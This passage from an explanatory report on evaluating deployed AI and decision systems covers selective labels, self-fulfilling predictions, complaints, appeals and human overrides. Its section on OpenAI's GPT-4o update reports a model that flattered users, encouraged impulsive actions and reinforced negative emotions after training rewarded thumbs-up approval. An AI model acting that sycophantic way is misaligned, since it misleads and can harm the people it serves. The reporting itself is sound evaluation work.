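*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per programmer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output began to rise when each programmer started using AI, not when the order came, and took about nine months to double.

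This is good evidence that the programmers wrote more code that their colleagues accepted, but it does not establish that customers got more from the software. A company may keep a change because it is harmless, or because nobody has found the fault yet. The researchers also had no records of reported defects, so they could not tell whether the additional bug fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in the new AI-written code.

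Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). A company that counted only code changes would have greatly overestimated its gains. Downloads are also a proxy, since people can download a program and never use it.

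The invented insurer could make the same mistake by counting closed claims. A wrongly refused claim counts as closed on the day of the refusal, and it counts twice if the customer appeals and the insurer handles it again.

### Selective labels

Accurate outcome records can still mislead, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants. A year later 300 of them have defaulted, so 95% of the approvals were right. The lender does not know how many of its 4,000 refusals were right, because its records would be the same whether 20% or 60% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. At 20%, it turned away 3,200 people who would have repaid, and at 60% it turned away 1,600.

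*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in decisions about bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

Selective labels also cause trouble when a lender uses past loans to evaluate or train a new model. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 10% default. Of the other 800, 30% would have defaulted, so the rate for the whole group would have been 26%. A model trained on the approved loans predicts 10% for everyone in the group, because the files don't include what the officer noticed in the interviews. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves all 1,000, it will expect 100 defaults and get 260.

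A common correction for unrepresentative samples, giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, can't help here because all the files are identical. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if officers refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no approved applicants with one to give more weight to. The researchers propose filling in some missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, which works only if the experts are right.

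Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, makes use of the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. It works best if chance determines who handles each case. A lender could use it as follows:

1. Find a lenient officer, who approved 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a stricter one, who approved 800 of a similar 1,000. Suppose 90 of the lenient officer's borrowers defaulted and 64 of the stricter officer's.
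2. Use the model to rank the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by risk, and remove the 100 riskiest.
3. Count the defaults among the remaining 800. If 35 of the 90 defaulters were among those removed, 55 remain.
4. Compare this with the stricter officer's 64 defaults at the same approval rate.

The model would have chosen better than the stricter officer, and the lender knows this without guessing what any refused applicant would have done. But the lender learns nothing about the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused, so it can't tell whether it should approve more than 90% of applicants.

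A form of selective labelling also affects the sepsis studies. In the 2026 evaluation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors took a sample to test for infection and gave antibiotics. If doctors missed a patient's sepsis and the model raised no alert, the evaluation would record the patient as not having sepsis and count the model as correct.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

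When a lender refuses a loan, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid, but a medical alert can change the very outcome the model predicted. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless they get early treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80, the model's measured performance gets worse because the 40 prevented cases look like false alarms.

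| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 40% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases detected | 80% | 67% |

Treatment prompted by the model's alerts prevented 40 cases of sepsis, but each of those alerts now counts as a false alarm. If treatment had worked for all 80 patients, every alert would count as a false alarm.

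Live alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study defined sepsis partly by doctors' orders, so an alert that led a doctor to order tests and antibiotics could make the patient more likely to meet that definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch from the first version, which suggests that the effect was small. But all four health systems had already used the first version's alerts, so the comparison cannot show how much either version's alerts had changed doctors' behaviour.

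Retraining on such data can undo the benefit. In the example, the hospital's new records show that flagged patients have a 20% risk of sepsis, but their risk without treatment is 40%. A model that learns the lower figure may stop flagging them, so they lose their early treatment and their risk goes back up.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises three scenarios. In the first, a hospital acted on a model that predicted deaths and then retrained it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. In the second, the hospital used a model for kidney injury before building one for deaths, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the third, two models used at the same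 time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second and third scenarios would be especially hard to notice because the team responsible for one model may not know what another model is doing. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, explains that a prediction can help prevent a patient's kidney injury and so change the data that other models rely on. How large these losses would be in a real hospital depends on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend recording when and how each prediction influences care.

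Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worst outlook, respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients more likely to benefit.

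Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. If the hospital follows a model and treats only the slow-growing group, 60 of that group still survive, but only 20 of the other group do. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

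A fall in the AUC doesn't reliably indicate harm either. The table shows the results van Amsterdam and colleagues derive for a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated nobody | Treats high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |
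| Treated everybody | Treats only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treated nobody | Treats patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treated everybody | Treats only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

The researchers suggest that a model's success might explain some of the poor results for deployed models. They mention the 2021 sepsis study as a possible case, but have no evidence that it was one. The first version's weak results may have had simpler causes. One possible cause is that it used antibiotic orders as an input, so it partly repeated what doctors already suspected.

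Checking calibration would expose the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients whose chance is now 20%. But a model also becomes badly calibrated if it correctly predicts a 20% risk of heart attack and leads doctors to halve that risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Perfect calibration after release is therefore a poor goal for a model meant to help people avoid the outcome it predicts.

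### Comparison groups and their ethical limits

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to approve some refused cases at random. If the lender gave loans to 400 of its 4,000 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 80 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate among all the refused at 20%, give or take about 4 percentage points. At an average loss of £3,000, these defaults would cost £240,000, less the interest from the 320 who repaid. The 80 borrowers would also be left with debt and damaged credit records. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but people who repay a small loan may default on a large one. The lender could also exclude the riskiest applicants, but it would then not learn how many of them would have repaid.

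Random audits are easier to justify when the check does little harm. The insurer can ask an expert to review refused claims without paying them first, and a hospital can offer an extra blood test to a random sample of patients its model rated low-risk. But a court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data, and a hospital can't reasonably withhold a treatment it knows to be effective.

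A hospital can test how well a model predicts by running it silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, so that the scores cannot affect the outcomes. This works best before release, because hospitals come to depend on a live system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both sepsis models silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. A silent test can't show whether the alerts help patients, since nobody acts on them.

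Measuring the benefit requires a comparison group that does not use the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly selects which doctors or hospitals have access to the model. The difference in average patient outcomes between the two groups is an estimate of the model's effect, even if the predictions changed the outcomes they were predicting. Assigning whole groups is often better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who sees alerts for half of their patients may start to treat the other half differently too. The Swedish mammography trial could assign women individually because each woman's scans went through screening either with or without AI support.

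An operator that plans to introduce the system everywhere can still do so in stages, in random order. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die at each of two hospitals. The first starts using a model in July, and by autumn its death rate is 8%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the model would appear to have lowered the rate by 2 percentage points. But at the second hospital, which does not have the model yet, the rate has fallen to 8.5%, perhaps because both hospitals adopted a new treatment guideline. The model's estimated effect is therefore only half a percentage point. With just two hospitals, even that difference could be due to chance, so a real study would need many more.

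A staggered rollout delays the benefits for some patients if the system works, and eventually exposes all of them to the harm if the system doesn't work and nobody stops the rollout. The delay is easier to defend when the benefit is uncertain, as it was for the first Epic model, which hundreds of hospitals used before outside researchers found that it performed poorly. The operator should decide in advance what result would make it stop the rollout, and use a confidence sequence so that it can stop as soon as one group is clearly doing worse.

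## Complaints and user reports as evidence of failure

Complaints don't have to be planned in advance, as a trial does, and they sometimes arrive within hours. They come from people who know things the operator doesn't, such as a patient who never took the drug listed in their notes. Complaints can therefore expose a failure that nobody thought to test for, but they are much worse at showing how common the failure is.

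### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that reads, edits and runs code on a programmer's computer. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the reports to three changes in the software around its models.

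| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new system prompt |

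Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so test prompts sent that way would have shown nothing wrong.

The first change, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, was deliberate. Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem, and at the high setting it sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and in April the company accepted that it had made the wrong trade-off.

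The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

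This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and many staff were using a different version from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

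The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A drop that small is easy to miss because detecting it takes many tasks. For example, telling a success rate of 80% from one of 77% with the usual 80% power takes about 2,900 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

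Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, partly because each change affected different sessions at different times. Suppose a company gets 1,000 complaints a week, and a bug doubles the complaint rate in the 5% of sessions that users resume after a break. The total rises to 1,050, which is easy to miss because chance typically moves it by about 32. Complaints from the resumed sessions rise from 50 to 100, while chance would typically move that count by only 7. The company would notice the bug quickly if it counted those sessions separately, but it would first need a reason to do so.

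The dispute became public before Anthropic had an explanation. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. It showed the agent reading less before editing and stopping early more often. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the main conclusion. He said that one setting in Laurenzo's analysis only hid the model's reasoning from view, and that Anthropic had announced the change to medium effort. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reports that many users suspected the company of rationing computing power, which Anthropic denied. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people had simply got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

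Some of the users' evidence was poor. In one widely shared test, the accuracy of Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the first figure came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Laurenzo, whose analysis was more careful, dated the decline from February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so either something else had also changed or part of the decline was not real.

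Estimates of the damage also varied widely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the head of the security company TrustedSec says his team measured a 47% drop in code quality. The same article cites tests by another security company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. These tests measured different things, and none measured the overall effect on users. But the users were right that something had gone wrong. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because people sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

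### Contradictory complaints and misleading approval

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

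Users' reports contradicted one another because their experiences differed. About 30% of Claude Code users who were active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages then tended to go to the same server, so one programmer could have problems all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

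Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. A report with the conversation attached therefore gives engineers evidence they might not otherwise be able to examine.

Discussing one of these bugs in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, though this bug was an exception. OpenAI's later investigation of complaints about Codex, its programming agent, had a less clear result. The complaints increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the main product statistics showed no immediate sign of trouble. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault but several small ones, including a bug that made the model switch languages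 mid-reply, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team had changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware, and its tests showed that some older machines performed slightly worse.

The investigation may have missed a cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, describes reporting in January 2026 that there was another cause in a version OpenAI had released on 1 October. If that account is right, this cause could explain some of the later complaints, but not those from September.

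In another case, OpenAI released a faulty update because early users responded well to it. The update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, began to roll out on 24 April 2025. It flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a small group of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

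That response was also weak evidence because the trial measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded the model for winning. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it also used such ratings to judge the trial. Its early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

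After the release, people posted examples online, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this fault was unusually well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everybody and a single screenshot could be funny or alarming. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond to those accounts as quickly. The problem was harder to fix, but the researchers suspect that scattered personal stories also put less pressure on a company than thousands of people posting about the same fault.

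### What a complaint count measures

A failure leads to a complaint only if somebody notices it, knows where to complain and bothers to do so. The expected number of complaints is therefore:

complaints = errors × P(notices) × P(knows where) × P(bothers) + unfounded complaints

Each probability applies to the people left after the previous step. Reporting bias arises when these probabilities differ between kinds of error, groups of people or periods. The count can then fall while errors rise, or rise while errors fall.

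Suppose the invented insurer refuses 200 valid claims in January and 400 in June. Between those months, it replaces its refusal letters, which quoted the relevant policy clause, with a one-line message in its app, and moves the complaints form to a page that few customers visit.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 200 | 400 |
| Customers who realise the refusal was wrong | 60% | 40% |
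| Of those, customers who know where to complain | 50% | 30% |
| Of those, customers who bother | 50% | 50% |
| Justified complaints | 30 | 24 |

Complaints have fallen by a fifth while wrongful refusals have doubled. A manager who watched only the complaints would probably conclude that the app was a success. Complaints may also triple in a week with no change in the system if a newspaper prints the address of the complaints form.

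Some errors produce almost no complaints. Claimants rarely object when an insurer pays an invalid claim, and users may even give a thumbs-up to a chatbot reply that praises their bad idea.

Even professionals responsible for checking an AI system's work report little. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a US hospital system where AI scribes draft doctors' notes from the conversation with the patient. Doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%, and all the comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors. The researchers point out that a doctor may correct a mistake in the note without telling anyone.

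Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, instead examined the notes that scribes had written. They tested three commercial products on the same 142 consultations and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on how strict the standard was. The consultations and setting differed from those at the US hospitals, and not every failure would matter to a patient. But if even the 28% figure applied at those hospitals, about 14,000 notes would have contained a failure, or 30 for every comment.

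### Appeals and overturn rates

An appeal gives the operator more information than a complaint does, because someone reviews the case and decides it again. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, covers only the decisions that people appealed.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays for, mostly for older people. For some treatments, a doctor must ask the insurer's permission in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That success rate can't be applied to all refusals, because most were never appealed. Successful appeals made up 9.3% of all refusals. If appeals were always decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere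 from 9.3%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 97.8%, if all the unappealed ones were wrong.

A random sample can narrow that range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used one. It sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and experts reviewed all but a few ineligible cases. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of such denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Its earlier work had found that about 75% of appealed denials were overturned, as JD Supra notes. The most likely reason for the gap is that people appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, and in those cases the original denial may have been correct on the evidence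 the insurer had.

The sample also suggests that appeals left many errors uncorrected. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019. If three-quarters of those appeals succeeded, appeals reversed under 6% of all refusals, less than half of the 13% that the inspector general's experts considered wrong.

A change in the overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the insurer refuses 2,000 claims a month, 200 of them wrongly. Its appeal form is so long that only 50 customers complete it, and 40 of them win, so the overturn rate is 80%. The insurer then introduces a one-page form, after which 300 customers appeal and 150 win, and the overturn rate falls to 50%. The system makes as many errors as before, but the insurer now corrects nearly four times as many of them.

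The same caution applies to comparisons between types of insurer. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* summarises KFF's figures for 2025, in which 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace plans that individuals buy. Medicare Advantage insurers also refused the smallest share of requests, 12% compared with 14% and 18%. Their refusals may have been the least accurate, or their patients may have appealed only the clearest mistakes.

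Appeals can expose a fault in a whole system. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and failed to report it while on benefits. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that this averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court but kept using the method on other people. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's consent, and in 2023 a Royal Commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

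In 2023, patients' families sued the US insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut off care after hospital stays. They based that figure on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only refusals that patients appealed, and the error rate among all refusals could be much lower.

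### Finding patterns in reports

The Robodebt tribunal settled cases one at a time, and many complaint systems do the same. Dai and colleagues give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. They contrast this with the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where officials look for a side effect that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Customers may prefer a system that answers each complaint, but an operator also needs to look for patterns across complaints to learn whether its system has a fault.

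An operator has to sort reports by what turned out to be wrong before it can count them usefully. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, another AI scribe, handled 107 comments over about three months. The team linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the result. In some cases, engineers fixed a fault, such as a prompt that confused past and current medication. In others, the software was working as designed, but the doctor had expected something else or wanted a feature that did not exist.

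The operator should also count how many people submitted the reports. In the US scribe study, software that groups similar comments found a cluster of 67 about sleep medicine, 17% of all safety-related comments. The cluster seemed to come largely from one sleep specialist who commented often. The problems may have been real, but the size of the cluster does not show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

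Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to test whether a system harms some groups more than others. It requires a denominator, in this case each group's share of everybody who used the system. The method compares that share with the group's share of the reports. The two are related as follows:

share of reports / share of users = relative error rate × relative reporting rate

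A group's relative error rate is its error rate divided by the average for all users. Its relative reporting rate is its number of reports per error divided by the average number for all users.

The insurer's claims with foreign-language documents make up 5% of the total. If complaints followed the same pattern, 5 in every 100 would come from these customers. Suppose 12 out of 100 do. Chance alone would produce 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time, so the group is clearly over-represented, by a factor of 2.4. The insurer doesn't know how readily these customers complain, but if it assumes that they make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per error as average, their error rate must be at least 2.4/1.25, or about 1.9, times the average.

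Checking many groups repeatedly raises the risk of false alarms, so the researchers divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the groups. One of their tests is a version of the gambler's bet used to construct confidence sequences.

The researchers tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. The betting test picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which had arrived by 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. However, this was a test in hindsight, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

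They also simulated complaints from people whom three large US mortgage lenders had refused, to find groups in which lenders unusually often turned down applicants with healthy finances. With an alarm level of 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to raise an alarm when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. In the first group it flagged, the true rate of such refusals was 70% above average. When healthy applicants were the least likely to complain, the test raised an alarm after 403 complaints, and the first group's true rate was still 65% above average. Raising the alarm level to 1.8 increased the number of complaints needed in the first case from 638 to more than 16,000, so an operator would do better to start with a low level and raise it later.

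To measure the group's actual error rate, the insurer has to check a random sample of its claims, including those nobody complained about. In the earlier example, the insurer would find that the system gets 12% of the foreign-language claims wrong, six times the average of 2%. These customers' share of complaints was only 2.4 times their share of claims because they made 0.4 times as many complaints per error as average, perhaps because the complaints form was in English. If they had made only a sixth as many, they would have accounted for 5% of complaints, the same as their share of claims, and the test would have found nothing unusual. The insurer therefore also needs to sample claims from groups that seldom complain.

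## Human overrides as a sign of error

Many operators have an employee review the system's decisions before they take effect, so an override can reveal a possible error before a customer complains. The override rate, the share of outputs that staff change or reject, is easy to track because software can count overrides, but it is hard to interpret.

### Why the rate alone is ambiguous

Suppose staff at the invented insurer review 1,000 of the system's decisions, 20 of which are wrong. They override 50 decisions, including 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The override rate is 5%, staff have caught half of the errors, and four in five overrides are mistaken.

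This review raised the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 50, because the staff removed 10 errors and added 40. If every claim is either payable or not, a mistaken override turns a right decision into a wrong one, so overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The insurer might still want this review if each error it caught cost more than four times as much as each one it added.

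The table shows how the same override rate can arise in very different ways, again for 1,000 decisions.

| | System's errors | Overrides | Justified overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive staff | 20 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Bad system, inattentive staff | 100 | 20 | 18 | 84 |
| Bad system, attentive staff | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Good system, distrustful staff | 20 | 100 | 18 | 84 |

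An operator that saw only an override rate of 2% could not tell whether 4 errors remained or 84. The rate depends on three unknown quantities:

override rate = error rate × share of errors overridden + (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overridden

In the first example, this is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.041 = 0.05. If the system's error rate doubled to 4% and the staff behaved as before, they would override about 59 decisions instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 7, so the insurer would probably not notice the increase.

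Some researchers treat a falling override rate as an improvement. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* describes a way to score the reliability of an AI system's diagnoses. The scores reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. For the diagnoses with the highest confidence scores, the rate fell to 1.7%. The clinicians may have learned to recognise good advice, or they may have trusted the scores and stopped checking. The override rate would fall in either case. Many medical studies don't report the rate. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four gave override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

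### Overrides in lending and the courts

To find out whether overrides help, researchers have to compare the results of people's decisions with an estimate of what would have happened if they had followed the system. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviewed the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and made the final decision.

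The officers lent more than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the model's terms, but the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms, and the difference in profit came mainly from the officers' larger loans. These results are therefore better evidence that officers' changes vary greatly in quality than that officers beat the model by a particular amount.

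The officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at peak hours or around national holidays, when they were probably tired. They also added less when they asked for financial data that the model had already processed, which the researchers treat as a sign of distrust. Most of these effects were small, and the largest was about 1.5% of the amount lent.

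In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. The officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, and conflicts of interest did less damage, although fatigue and distrust of the model did more damage than before.

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu about another lending experiment, which varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Officers who saw them were better at noticing when the factors contradicted one another. They did not override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides more often corrected a real mistake. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers, with no significant rise in risky approvals. Lu also found that disagreeing too often made decisions worse, because the algorithm was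 usually right. An earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta gave some of 428 lenders more freedom to depart from a credit model. On average, these lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others did.

Research on bail has found less benefit. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a US city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations on which defendants to release before trial. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

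The 54% could mean that the judges assessed the defendants differently, or that they were willing to accept more risk than the algorithm's designers. To separate the two, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge. The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

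The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems. The weaker judges were more easily influenced by irrelevant events. After a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer defendants in unrelated cases in the sessions that followed.

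*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which a pretrial risk score's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. These results are less favourable to the algorithm than those of Angelova and colleagues, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The score in the trial recommended cash bail too readily, whereas their comparison at equal release rates removes any difference in overall harshness.

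Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and find little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In the randomised trial of 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time.

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. The results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed it has some protection from blame if the defendant reoffends. An employee at the insurer might likewise accept a doubtful refusal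 because an override requires a long form.

### Staff who received wrong scores

In lending and bail, it is hard to tell which individual recommendations were wrong. But a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff responded to scores the system had miscalculated.

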